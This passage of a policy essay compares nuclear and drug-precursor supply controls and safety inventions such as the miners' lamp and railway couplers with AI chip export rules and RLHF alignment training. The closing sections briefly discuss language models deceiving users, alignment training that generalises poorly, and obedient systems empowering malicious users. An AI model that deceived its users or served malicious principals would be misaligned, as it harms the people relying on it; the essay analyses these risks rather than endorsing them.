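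*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that the controls are now mostly ineffective. The basic gas centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and Kemp thinks nearly every country could now make one without foreign help or restricted materials. *Expert* (2014), Nextgov's report on the paper, cites Kemp's count of 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with modest resources. By this account, access to technology stopped being the main constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

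Iraq's failure shows that a centrifuge programme could still go badly wrong after that. But Kemp's argument fits Kroenig's finding about domestic industry and what one would expect of any decades-old technology. Machine tools and engineering knowledge improve for reasons unrelated to weapons, so a control that delayed a buyer by ten years in 1975 may cause a far shorter delay today. If so, there are few nuclear powers now more because governments do not want the bomb, or fear the consequences of seeking it, than because uranium is hard to enrich.

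### A safer fuel for research reactors

Changing the fuel in research reactors was another way to reduce the supply of weapons material. These reactors produce neutrons for experiments and make medical isotopes. Many ran on highly enriched uranium, which a government could divert or a thief could steal. In 1978 the US Department of Energy began a programme, which became known as the RERTR Program, to develop fuels with less than 20 percent uranium-235, the conventional limit for low-enriched uranium. The programme also developed ways to make medical isotopes without highly enriched uranium.

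Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent contains less than a quarter as much uranium-235 as weapons-grade uranium, which is enriched to about 90 percent. A reactor that needs the same amount of uranium-235 in the same space must therefore hold more than four times as much uranium. An existing fuel, uranium silicide, was dense enough for many reactors, but others needed a denser fuel that had not yet been invented.

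By December 2025 the department had converted 111 reactors or verified that they had shut, a little over two a year on average, according to *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) from the NNSA, the department's nuclear security agency. Shutdowns account for a good part of the total, and they don't show whether the new fuel works. An earlier count by the programme had more than 70 conversions and nearly 30 shutdowns.

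The 111th case was a small research facility at Kyoto University with three reactor cores. One core switched to the standard silicide fuel in 2024. The other two needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel, which took about a decade of joint work. A Korean institute turned the alloy into powder, and the French manufacturer Framatome pressed it and made a special aluminium casing. The change benefited the facility's owners because it can now test fuels for new reactor designs.

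### The reactors that have not converted

The remaining reactors are mostly high-performance ones, which produce intense beams of neutrons from a small core. They have little room for extra uranium, and their fuel has to survive severe heat and radiation. Researchers at Munich's FRM II began working on conversion in 2003, but the reactor had still not converted 23 years later. Several materials failed their tests before plates of solid uranium-molybdenum passed one in 2025, according to MLZ's *Important fuel test for FRM II successful* (2025). World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Framatome made the first trial plates for the reactor from depleted uranium.

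The successful test took place in BR2, a Belgian reactor that had not yet converted to lower-enriched fuel. Its operator did not ask regulators for permission to use that fuel until 2026 (gHale, 2026, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*). European researchers are developing three candidate fuels in parallel, according to *Qualification of advanced LEU fuels for high-power research reactor conversion designs*. In the United States, papers at an American Nuclear Society (2025) meeting described continuing work on reactors at MIT, the University of Missouri and Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

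Incentives are part of the explanation, as well as engineering. Scientists who use these reactors would lose experiments if a new fuel weakened the beam, and operators have no reason to accept that loss to reduce a risk that falls on everyone. FRM II's licence addresses this by requiring conversion as soon as a suitable fuel exists. The rule gives the operator certainty, but much depends on who decides what is suitable. The Munich team expects its redesigned core to keep the reactor's scientific performance and its 60-day operating cycle.

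### Withholding compared with replacing

Denial requires little direct government spending. It hurts exporters who lose sales and customers with peaceful plans, which is why Britain's trade department hesitated and why France feared that developing countries would see the suppliers as a cartel. Replacement costs the sponsor more. The United States has paid for fuel research for nearly half a century, and the Department of Energy (2025) still requested money for conversions in its 2026 budget.

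Replacement, once it has happened, lasts longer than denial. An operator who wanted to go back to highly enriched fuel would need a new supply, a new safety case and a new licence, and would gain little. Denial has to succeed every year against every buyer, and it gets harder as industry spreads. The Khan network exploited a period when the suppliers had stopped meeting, and their 1992 agreement could not recover the designs.

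Denial also requires suppliers to agree, and one supplier's refusal can open a gap for every buyer, as France's did. Replacement instead needs the consent of each user, who will usually give it if the new input works as well as the old one. It is therefore slow with demanding users and cannot stop a government that wants weapons, as Pakistan's did. Like unleaded petrol, low-enriched fuel specifically serves the safer use, but it helps only people who want that use.

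So replacing a dangerous input suits the many users who hold it for harmless reasons, while denying access suits the few who want it because it is dangerous. Each approach also makes the other easier. If nearly all research reactors run on low-enriched fuel, a request for weapons-grade uranium looks suspicious, and suppliers can refuse it without harming science.

### Where chips resemble fissile material

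People who propose controlling AI through computing power often have this history in mind. Advanced chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and training a leading model takes many of them. Software, like a bomb design, is much easier to copy. Chip export rules therefore focus on the input that is hardest to copy or produce, as the nuclear suppliers' controls did.

But highly enriched uranium has few civilian users, most of whom can eventually manage without it, whereas hospitals, banks and universities all use AI chips. A policy that withholds chips must either harm some of those users or reliably distinguish them from the dangerous ones. Customers can also rent chips over the internet without the chips crossing a border, while a bomb-maker must physically possess the uranium.

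A chip shortage is also less decisive than a shortage of fissile material. A country without enough fissile material cannot build a bomb, but a developer with half the chips can train a smaller model or train for longer. Better algorithms also steadily reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. A chip control therefore only slows progress, and its effect fades unless governments keep tightening it.

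Chips are easier to deal with than fissile material in one respect, because they lose most of their value within several years as faster ones arrive. Fissile material stays dangerous for a very long time, so Venezuela's uranium still needed guarding three decades after it was last used. A government that sold too many chips in 2022 would have a much smaller problem by 2030, if it had stopped selling the new ones.

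Chips lack an equivalent of low-enriched fuel. The 20 percent limit works because most reactors can run on fuel enriched below it, while a bomb-maker would have to enrich that fuel further. A comparable chip would have to serve ordinary customers well but be a poor choice for training a dangerous model. Nobody has shown that such a chip is possible, since the same arithmetic trains a medical model and a model that finds ways to break into computers.

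## Chemical precursors of methamphetamine

The effects of cutting off an essential input are easier to see in the illegal trade in methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant, than in nuclear export controls. The methamphetamine trade adapts within months, and hospitals, police forces and treatment clinics record the results. A nuclear export control may take decades to succeed or fail, and governments keep much of the evidence secret.

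Methamphetamine producers need *precursors*, chemicals that become part of the finished product and also have lawful uses, such as in cold medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that making the main precursors takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so production is concentrated. The other ingredients are widely available and have many substitutes, so they are poor targets.

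### The shortage of 1995

In mid-1995, US authorities closed two suppliers thought to provide more than half of the precursor used by illegal methamphetamine producers nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared records from before and after the closure. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Sellers who are short of the drug can dilute it instead of charging more, so purity matters as much as price. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50 percent and treatment admissions by 35 percent. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent, and felony arrests for the drug fell by 50 percent.

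Other events could explain a change that followed the policy, so it helps to look at drugs that the policy did not touch. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a review of 26 studies, reports that Californian hospital admissions and positive drug tests for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change. A general decline in drug use therefore cannot explain the fall. Reports from the time are also consistent with an effect of the policy. A Santa Cruz County document (1998) records that methamphetamine-related emergency visits rose in the first half of 1995 and fell in the second, when several western cities, including Los Angeles and San Diego, reported shortages.

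The price returned to its pre-shortage level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were approaching theirs within eighteen months.

National figures are less clear. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, found no rise in the national price series in 1995 and no dip in survey estimates of new users. But emergency visits involving methamphetamine fell by 31 percent nationally, while those involving other drugs rose by 6 percent. There was probably a severe shortage in the western cities where the drug was most common, and a much milder one elsewhere. It is also uncertain how much of the shortage the closure caused, because a stricter federal regulation on precursors took effect that August. Giommoni and colleagues count the closure and the regulation as two separate successes, although much of the evidence for both comes from the same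 fall.

Reuter and Caulkins also warn against judging such a policy by its peak effect, since the benefit depends on the total over time. If hospital admissions halved at once and then rose steadily back to normal over eighteen months, the average reduction would be a quarter, and the shortage would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. A permanent 10 percent cut would prevent as many in less than four years. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no substantial fall in property or violent crime, which had been a hoped-for benefit.

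### New sellers and new inputs

Producers recovered partly by finding new suppliers and partly by switching chemicals. *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990s*, an account of work by the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), describes traffickers turning to substitute precursors and diverting shipments from American and foreign distributors. The DEA won close cooperation from the Swiss, Czech and Indian governments, but only limited cooperation elsewhere.

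The laws also left gaps. A 1988 law covered the main precursors in bulk but not in processed form. Later laws extended the controls to some medicines and then to smaller purchases, but for years they exempted certain kinds of packaging. Dobkin and colleagues report that after each federal law, producers moved to whatever source remained unregulated.

This has continued on a larger scale. According to *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, a summary by the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), traffickers relied increasingly on a newer group of precursors between 2014 and 2021. When some of these came under international control, traffickers in some countries seem to have gone back to the older ones. Seizures of the finished drug tripled between 2014 and 2024, while seizures of its precursors fell by 85 percent. Something similar may be happening with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. NSDPI's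 *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026) found that the volume of precursor shipments had stayed broadly stable since 2020, although the routes, companies and chemicals had all changed.

### Cold medicines and the move to Mexico

By the early 2000s, many small American laboratories were getting their precursors from cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and made shops keep them out of customers' reach, and most also required identification. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. This design is stronger than the one available for 1995, when the change affected all states at once.

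The laws reduced the number of laboratories that police discovered by about 36 percent. The true reduction may have been larger, since some police forces used the shops' sales records to find laboratories they would otherwise have missed. Total production capacity within a state fell by about 26 percent. But the price of the drug barely moved, and there was no detectable change in arrests or in positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients.

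Imports explain much of this. Judging by seizures, they made up about 53 percent of American consumption in 2004 and came mostly from Mexico. If so, removing a quarter of domestic production would have cut total supply by only about 12 percent, even without the additional imports that replaced it. Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, estimate that the controls raised the cost of producing the drug in the United States by 114 to 190 percent. The import share rose from around 60 percent to between 75 and 85 percent in the areas nearest the Mexican border, and from 40 percent to between 60 and 75 percent in the areas farthest away. They estimate that this switch prevented 62 to 83 percent of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have caused. That still left an increase of 30 to 55 percent, which Dobkin and colleagues did not find.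 The two studies differ on the price, but both conclude that production elsewhere made up for much of the loss.

Stricter rules gave the same result. After Mississippi began to require a prescription for these medicines in 2010, laboratory seizures fell by between 50 and 77 percent, but Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

Having fewer laboratories benefits the people who live near them, because the work is dangerous and leaves toxic waste. But larger producers replaced the small ones. DEA's *Methamphetamine Seizures Continue to Climb in the Midwest* (2019) says the restrictions eventually forced American producers out of business and Mexican cartels filled the gap. Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico's domestic market* describes the Mexican product as purer and cheaper. By 2023, the samples in DEA's *CY 2023 Methamphetamine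 Annual Report* (2025) averaged about 95 percent purity, higher than before the 1995 shortage. Felbab-Brown (2026) told a Senate caucus that Mexican groups had set up laboratories in Europe and Africa in the previous five years and taught local criminals their methods. The cartels were already the main suppliers before the state laws, so they would probably have grown anyway, but the laws removed some of their competitors.

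### What decides how long a shortage lasts

A shortage lasts until the fastest replacement arrives. Suppose a new distributor could restore supply in four months, a different input in twelve, and a foreign plant in twenty-four. Blocking the distributor would extend the shortage from four months to twelve. Blocking the foreign plant would not extend it unless the other two routes were also blocked.

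A simple model shows how the main factors interact. Let *b* be the number of months a new supplier needs to build capacity, *n* the number of people who could become suppliers, and *p* the chance that any one of them decides to do so in a given month. If they decide independently, the average number of months until the first is producing is about

*b* + 1/(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

The second term is the wait for somebody to decide:

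| Potential suppliers | Wait if each has a 2% monthly chance of entering | Wait if the chance is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 months | 25 months |
| 10 | 5.5 months | 3 months |
| 100 | 1.2 months | 1 month |

A severe shortage raises the price, which raises *p* and attracts new suppliers who will end the shortage. Enforcement can lower both *p* and *n*, but only in the places it reaches. A single new supplier will seldom replace all of the lost supply, so a full recovery takes longer than the model suggests.

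The 1995 closure succeeded at first because supply was concentrated. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's conclusion that the closure may have been the DEA's greatest success against a major drug, and that it resulted from "a highly concentrated input supply market". But *n* counts potential suppliers as well as current ones, so it would be large even if two firms held half the market, if fifty others could enter within weeks.

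The breadth of a control matters for the same reason. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, traffickers apparently bought precursors in neighbouring countries that had not. Of the 37 interventions that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, both company closures were effective, as were five of the ten wholesale controls and seven of the 25 retail controls. These counts suggest that interventions work better higher in the supply chain. They provide little evidence about the strictness of enforcement, which none of the studies examined in depth.

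The effects of some controls lasted much longer. After a 1989 US law restricted chemicals used to make heroin and cocaine, heroin prices rose by 93 percent and supply stayed lower for two to five years. In 2006 the United States restricted a direct substitute for one of the cocaine chemicals, just after production and export of the substitute had surged. The estimated number of people who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32 percent, with little recovery for several years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine and heroin producers have fewer chemical substitutes and cannot move as easily. This is plausible, but only a few studies, mostly by the same researchers, support the long-lasting effects. The reviewers sensibly suggest testing this by looking for the same disruption in other countries that import South American cocaine.

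After Mexico closed a chemical company in March 2007, the estimated number of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by 35 percent, or about half a million people. R&D World reports that the number generally stayed below its earlier level until the study ended in 2014. Mexico also banned a main precursor in 2008, which may have prolonged the effect, and many other things could have influenced drug use over those seven years.

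### Chips and software

Advanced chips and drug precursors both come from a few large producers, but chip producers take much longer to replace. A chemical trader can find another warehouse in weeks, while a leading chip factory takes years to build, needs more time before it runs well, and depends on machines that hardly anyone makes. Suppose the model has ten potential suppliers, and each one's chance of entering doubles from 2 to 4 percent a month. The average shortage then shrinks by nearly 40 percent if building capacity takes one month, but by about 5 percent if it takes four years. High profits can therefore end a precursor shortage quickly but do much less to shorten a chip shortage, at least while the control covers every existing factory.

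When one country restricts its chip exports while another sells similar chips, the cold medicine laws are the better comparison. After those laws, methamphetamine buyers turned to Mexican producers, who already had some capacity, so they didn't have to wait for anyone to build more. The restricting country should likewise expect chip buyers to switch, and the extra sales would help its rival expand. Buyers can respond even faster by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, or adapting as Chinese AI firms have.

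Chips also last longer than precursors, which a producer uses up with every batch. Production can fall within weeks of a precursor supplier closing, but a chip supplier's customers keep the chips they already have when it stops selling. A chip restriction should therefore take effect more slowly than the 1995 closure, and a government that waits for visible danger before imposing one may see little benefit in the first months.

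For software methods, which are easy to copy, *b* is close to zero. Secrecy may delay their spread, but once a training technique is public or one copy has leaked, a restriction will add almost no delay.

### When a short delay is worth having

Even a drug shortage of a few months does some good, because each month of lower use prevents some deaths and hospital stays. Likewise, a month with fewer successful AI-assisted frauds is a gain even if the criminals later recover.

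However, if a disaster has to happen only once to do its damage and the safeguard against it is four months late, a three-month delay only postpones the disaster, which has some value. A short restriction is therefore most useful when a particular safeguard is nearly ready.

Surprise is another reason to time a restriction carefully. The 1995 closure surprised producers who depended heavily on a few suppliers. A second such closure would probably achieve less, because producers who have been through one shortage have reason to keep stocks and a second supplier. Likewise, if a government restricts chips early for a minor purpose, developers may learn to manage without them before a more serious need arises.

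The costs can also outlast the benefits. *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* (Blemings and Cunningham, 2024) argues that the controls were probably cost-effective at first. Producers then adapted, but people with colds still had to follow the rules. Suppose a control brings benefits worth 10 in its first year and half as much in each year after that, and costs lawful users 2 every year. Over the first three years, the benefits total 17.5 and the costs total 6. In the fourth year the benefit is only 1.25, less than that year's cost, and by the end of the tenth year the total costs exceed the total benefits. A restriction that expires after three years unless the government can show it still works would keep most of the gain.

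## Safety techniques that also widen use, from miners' lamps to alignment training

Governments controlled drug precursors to make a harmful trade more difficult. Safety equipment instead makes a dangerous activity less harmful. People often respond by doing more of it, or by doing it in places they used to avoid, which makes the equipment a complement of the activity.

Total harm is the harm per use multiplied by the amount of use. If a safeguard cuts the harm per use by a fraction *f*, total harm falls only if use grows by less than

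*f*/(1 − *f*)

A lamp that halved deaths per ton of coal would save no lives overall once miners dug twice as much. A railway coupler that cut injuries per car by 85 percent would keep total injuries below their old level until there were nearly seven times as many cars.

### The miners' safety lamp

Coal seams give off methane, which miners called firedamp, and a candle can ignite it. In 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. The chemist Humphry Davy and the colliery engineer George Stephenson each produced a safer lamp in 1815, almost certainly independently (James 2015, *Safety Underground*). Davy soon settled on a design that enclosed the flame in wire gauze. Firedamp could enter and burn inside, but the gauze absorbed so much heat that the gas outside did not catch fire.

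Before the Davy lamp, the only substitute for a naked flame was the steel mill, a hand-turned device that gave off sparks. It was hard work to operate, so two people had to take turns, and it could still cause an explosion. The Davy lamp cost five or six shillings and replaced the steel mill completely.

The mining engineer John Buddle, in *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829), told the House of Lords that the safety lamp had made explosions less common. But average loss of life had stayed "nearly about the same" over the previous 34 years, and the lamp had been in use for slightly less than half of that time. Buddle attributed this to owners working more dangerous mines, which they could not have worked without the lamp. Old collieries had also reopened and were producing some of the best coal.

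A House of Commons committee reached a similar view in 1835. According to *Coal Mines Inspection*, a nineteenth-century history, the committee counted 447 deaths in the eighteen years before the safety lamp and 538 in the eighteen years after, an increase of a fifth. It attributed the increase to higher output, more extensive workings and the opening of gassier seams.

The figures are poor, because many counties sent the committee no returns. Defects in the lamp may also have caused some of the deaths. When the committee had every known type tested in a London laboratory, gas exploded inside all but one. The committee regretted that Davy's warnings to some friends about the lamp's limits were not more widely known. Some miners may have died because they trusted the lamp too much, rather than because it led them to work more dangerous seams.

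James gives a more favourable measure, deaths per million tons of coal, which in the north-east rose steeply until 1815 and then fell just as steeply. This is compatible with the committee's count, because if output doubled while deaths rose by a fifth, deaths per ton would have fallen by 40 percent. Neither measure gives a miner's own chance of dying in a given year, which depends on how many men worked underground. Most likely, the lamp made each ton of coal safer to dig, and mine owners took most of the benefit as extra coal.

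Better ventilation might have had the same result. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions* mentions a proposal to drive out the firedamp with steam jets, which would have made the lamp unnecessary. But an owner who could clear a gassy seam would also have had a reason to work it.

### Brakes and couplers on American railways

In the 1880s, American brakemen joined freight cars by standing between them as they came together, guiding an iron link into place and dropping a pin through it. To slow the train, they climbed along the roofs and turned the hand brakes car by car. McDonald (1993) says in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* that people judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. In 1893, one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 was killed.

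Better equipment already existed. George Westinghouse adapted his air brake to long freight trains in about 1887, and Ely Janney developed an automatic coupler around the same time, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. The air brake let the driver slow the cars from the engine, and the coupler locked when two cars met.

Both inventions had the same waiting problem as the motor maker and the loom maker. Railways exchanged cars constantly, so one company's new coupler was of limited use until the others fitted a matching one. Some states had required automatic couplers, but their laws led companies to adopt different types. In his address *Prevention of Railroad Accidents*, Interstate Commerce Commission member McChord (1913) said this made matters worse. Congress therefore passed a national law in March 1893, *An act to promote the safety of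 employees and travelers upon railroads*, now known as the Safety Appliance Act. It required automatic couplers on every car in interstate traffic and power brakes on enough cars for the driver to control the train. The railways obtained extensions that delayed the law's full effect until August 1900.

McChord's figures cover all railway employees:

| | 1893 | 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Killed in coupling accidents | 433 | 209 |
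| Injured in coupling accidents | 11,277 | 2,966 |
| Killed or injured per million cars and engines | 9,008 | 1,323 |
| Average train load (tons) | 184 | 383 |
| Freight (billion ton-miles) | 94 | 254 |

Railroad use grew too. McChord thought the longer trains and heavier equipment would have been "quite impossible" without the new brakes and couplers, which also saved time assembling trains. But the number of cars and engines less than doubled, while casualties per million of them fell by 85 percent, so total casualties fell by nearly three quarters.

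Once every car had the new couplers, growing traffic began to offset the safety gain. In McDonald's figures for trainmen alone, coupling deaths rose 93 percent, from 141 in 1902 to 272 in 1907, while the number of trainmen rose 41 percent. Better reporting may explain part of the rise in deaths.

Based on Aldrich's rates, annual deaths from coupling and braking fell from about 5 per thousand trainmen around 1889 to 2.8 in 1901, while deaths from all other causes rose from about 3.5 to 4.5. Longer trains and crowded tracks may have contributed to the rise, but their effect cannot be separated from that of other changes on the railways using these figures.

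The law does not deserve all the credit. Aldrich reports that railways had begun to fit the equipment after 1888, partly because it raised productivity, and that nearly a quarter of cars had automatic couplers in 1893. But Usselman (1984) notes in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* that freight trains got air brakes much more gradually than passenger trains did. The law probably helped most by making every company act, and to a common standard. It also needed enforcement. Inspectors found about 312 defective cars per thousand in 1904 and 45 per thousand in 1911.

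The coupler did better than the lamp partly because it removed the brakeman from between the cars, whereas the lamp let the miner go further into the gas.

### Training a model on human preferences

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. At that stage, it may contain a great deal of knowledge, but it may respond to a user's question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. *Alignment training* is meant to make a model act as people intend.

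The most influential method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a sample of requests. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 requests.
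2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score any answer by how much people would like it.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 further requests. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

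The reward model turns rankings into scores by assuming that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + *e*^(*r*_B − *r*_A))

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that people prefer A about 73 percent of the time, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

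The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also wrote about a quarter fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased. At first the training made the model worse at some standard language tests. The researchers call this decline an "alignment tax", and they removed most of it by mixing in some of the original kind of training.

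This training complements adoption because it made the small model easier to use than the large one, even though the small model contained no more knowledge. A customer who wants a summary gains little from a model that contains more knowledge but does not produce the summary.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built with the same method. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, according to a Reuters report quoted in the discussion under Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

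### Safety scores that rise with capability

If the same training makes a model both safer and more useful, a developer can present almost any improvement as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far this problem extends to safety benchmarks.

They collected the scores of 26 chatbots on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They measured each model's capability by the weighted combination of test scores that varied most between models, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then measured how closely the capability ranking matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical. If five models were in the same order on both lists except for two pairs of neighbours that swapped places, the correlation would be 80 percent.

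MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that measures how well answers match human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with general capability. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models, had a correlation of 62.1 percent. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and Ren and colleagues regard anything below 40 percent as low. Both benchmarks correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore improve its "alignment" scores by training a larger model.

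One explanation is that these benchmarks measure *business alignment*, meaning how well a model does the work that customers want. The InstructGPT data fits this. Its requests came mainly from OpenAI's customers. In the ranking data, 46 percent of requests asked the model to write something, 12 percent asked a general question, and 11 percent asked for help brainstorming. Training a model on such requests would reveal little about how it behaves when it could gain by deceiving its user.

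The study measures correlations across models, which do not show that a particular safety technique raises capability. A low correlation also does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out. The models date from 2024 or earlier. It was reasonable to examine a benchmark of human preferences, because laboratories described preference training as safety work. But that choice is easy to criticize, since few people would call Chatbot Arena a test of whether AI is dangerous.

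### Did the method speed up AI?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, so he has an interest in defending it. He argues that the method helped researchers study harder problems and did little to speed up AI development. His argument depends on several premises, and critics have disputed each one.

Christiano argued in January 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mattered little commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with ordinary users and made it much easier to access, and because people had not noticed how good language models had become. One critic replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability. The critic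 later pointed to Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which was often hostile to users and seemed to have had only the next-best training, though the claim about its training rested on an outsider's guess.

Ouyang and colleagues' results offer better evidence. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only by imitation about 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a one-point difference on the reward model's scale. That is a clear improvement, but much smaller than the improvement over the original GPT-3. Imitation alone would probably have produced a popular chatbot, though a somewhat worse one.

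The two sides were closer on the total effect than they first seemed. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted this as possible, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the money would speed progress towards general AI perhaps three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, and that ChatGPT might also have set off a race between Google and Microsoft. On those assumptions, the delay could have been several months.

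Christiano expected that other OpenAI researchers would otherwise have soon built the same method or something equally good. The critic replied that, long after GPT-3's release, no capability-focused laboratory had set up the method except Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI. The forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* adds that markets are efficient only when enough informed people are competing. Few researchers were working at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure.

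Other critics accept the premise and draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that companies will pay for this training if they need it to sell their products, so safety researchers should work on problems that the market ignores. The railways are a partial precedent, since they had started fitting automatic couplers before the law required it. Christiano answers that doing something sooner still matters. This is true, but if an earlier start brought forward research on harder safety problems, it also brought forward the harmful investment.

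A small one-time boost to capability brings later advances forward only slightly, even if progress compounds. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that compounding turns a little extra progress at an early stage into a lot later on. Suppose capability doubles every year and somebody suddenly raises it by 1 percent. It will then stay 1 percent higher than it would have been, and the absolute gap will keep growing. But any given level will arrive only about five days sooner, because everyone else would have taken five days to make the same 1 percent of progress. As a commenter on the post pointed out, compounding doesn't increase the time saved.

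The result changes if the push raises the rate of progress. If a dangerous level of capability is twenty years away and progress becomes 2 percent faster permanently, it arrives almost five months sooner. If the increase lasts only one year, it arrives about a week sooner. The argument about being early depends on whether ChatGPT caused a temporary or lasting rise in investment. A race between large companies would most plausibly make the effect last, but neither side had a good estimate of that.

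Christiano feared that holding back the method would create an overhang, in which people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly. He compared holding it back to opposing improvements to the tax code to keep taxes painful. The earlier forum post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* goes further and argues that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. For example, InstructGPT's confident-sounding nonsense gave them an early case of something like deception.

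Critics reply that using up an overhang itself makes AI more capable. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* uses the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Only a small circle knew of it for a few years, and laboratories began training models to do it once it became widely known. One commenter suggested that using up an overhang is clearly good only if the overhang would almost certainly end soon anyway and nobody invests more because they have seen what the systems can do. ChatGPT did not meet the second condition. There is also a tradeoff between the quality and amount of research time. Researchers might have ten years before advanced AI but work with the relevant kind of system only in the last two, or have six years and work with it throughout. The second is better if most useful safety work needs the real system,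 but worse if the work depends on theory or on legislators who only need time.

Christiano is probably right that one technique moved the date of advanced AI by weeks rather than years. Whether the work was worthwhile still depends on what safety researchers gained from it.

### How far the training reaches

The benefit depends partly on whether the training carries over to situations it did not cover. Ouyang and colleagues found some signs that it does. InstructGPT could summarise computer code and answer questions about it, and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although such requests were very rare in its training. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data also preferred its answers about as often as contractors who had supplied some. But InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as inventing facts, hedging at length on easy questions and missing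 false premises.

Following an instruction in another language is a much easier test than behaving well in a situation that offers a new way to do harm. Some researchers argue that a model's capabilities might carry over to unfamiliar situations better than its alignment does. Ren and colleagues consider intuitive arguments like this unreliable and call for measurement instead.

Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging account in December, when writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, because the first shows that some kinds of training can carry over and the second describes how often training falls short in practice. Anthropic's reports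 of these failures are more credible because it sells Claude.

If the training generalises poorly, it resembles the lamp even more closely. It best covers the situations that ordinary customers encounter, and their satisfaction leads companies to use the model more widely. Rare situations where the model might do serious harm get the least coverage. Wider use will sometimes expose failures in these situations while they are still minor, but it also gives them more chances to occur.

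Training that generalised perfectly would still leave the problem of misuse. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that an entirely obedient superintelligent system could do great damage if it served a dictator or a doomsday cult. Nielsen considers the central issue to be how much power a system confers, whether on its user or on itself. A model that follows instructions better is also more useful to malicious users. Developers can use the same training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This helps while they control the model and want it to refuse, but not when they misuse it themselves.

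### Separating safety work that unlocks use

A funder who wants to reduce risk needs to distinguish work that mainly gets AI into use from work that mainly reveals or limits danger. One test is whether any likely result of the work would lead somebody to use AI less or release it later. If every likely result leads to more use, the work mainly gets AI into use. Another test is whether a company that cared only about sales would pay for the work.

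The miners' lamp can lead to more mining or less, depending on how people use it. As a light, it only ever led to more. But the shape and colour of its flame also show how much methane is in the air, and Adams, in *Humphry Davy and the Murder Lamp*, calls it first and foremost a methane detector. Mine officials kept carrying it long after electric lamps had replaced it as a light. An official who sees the flame change can send the men out, so using the lamp as a detector can reduce mining.

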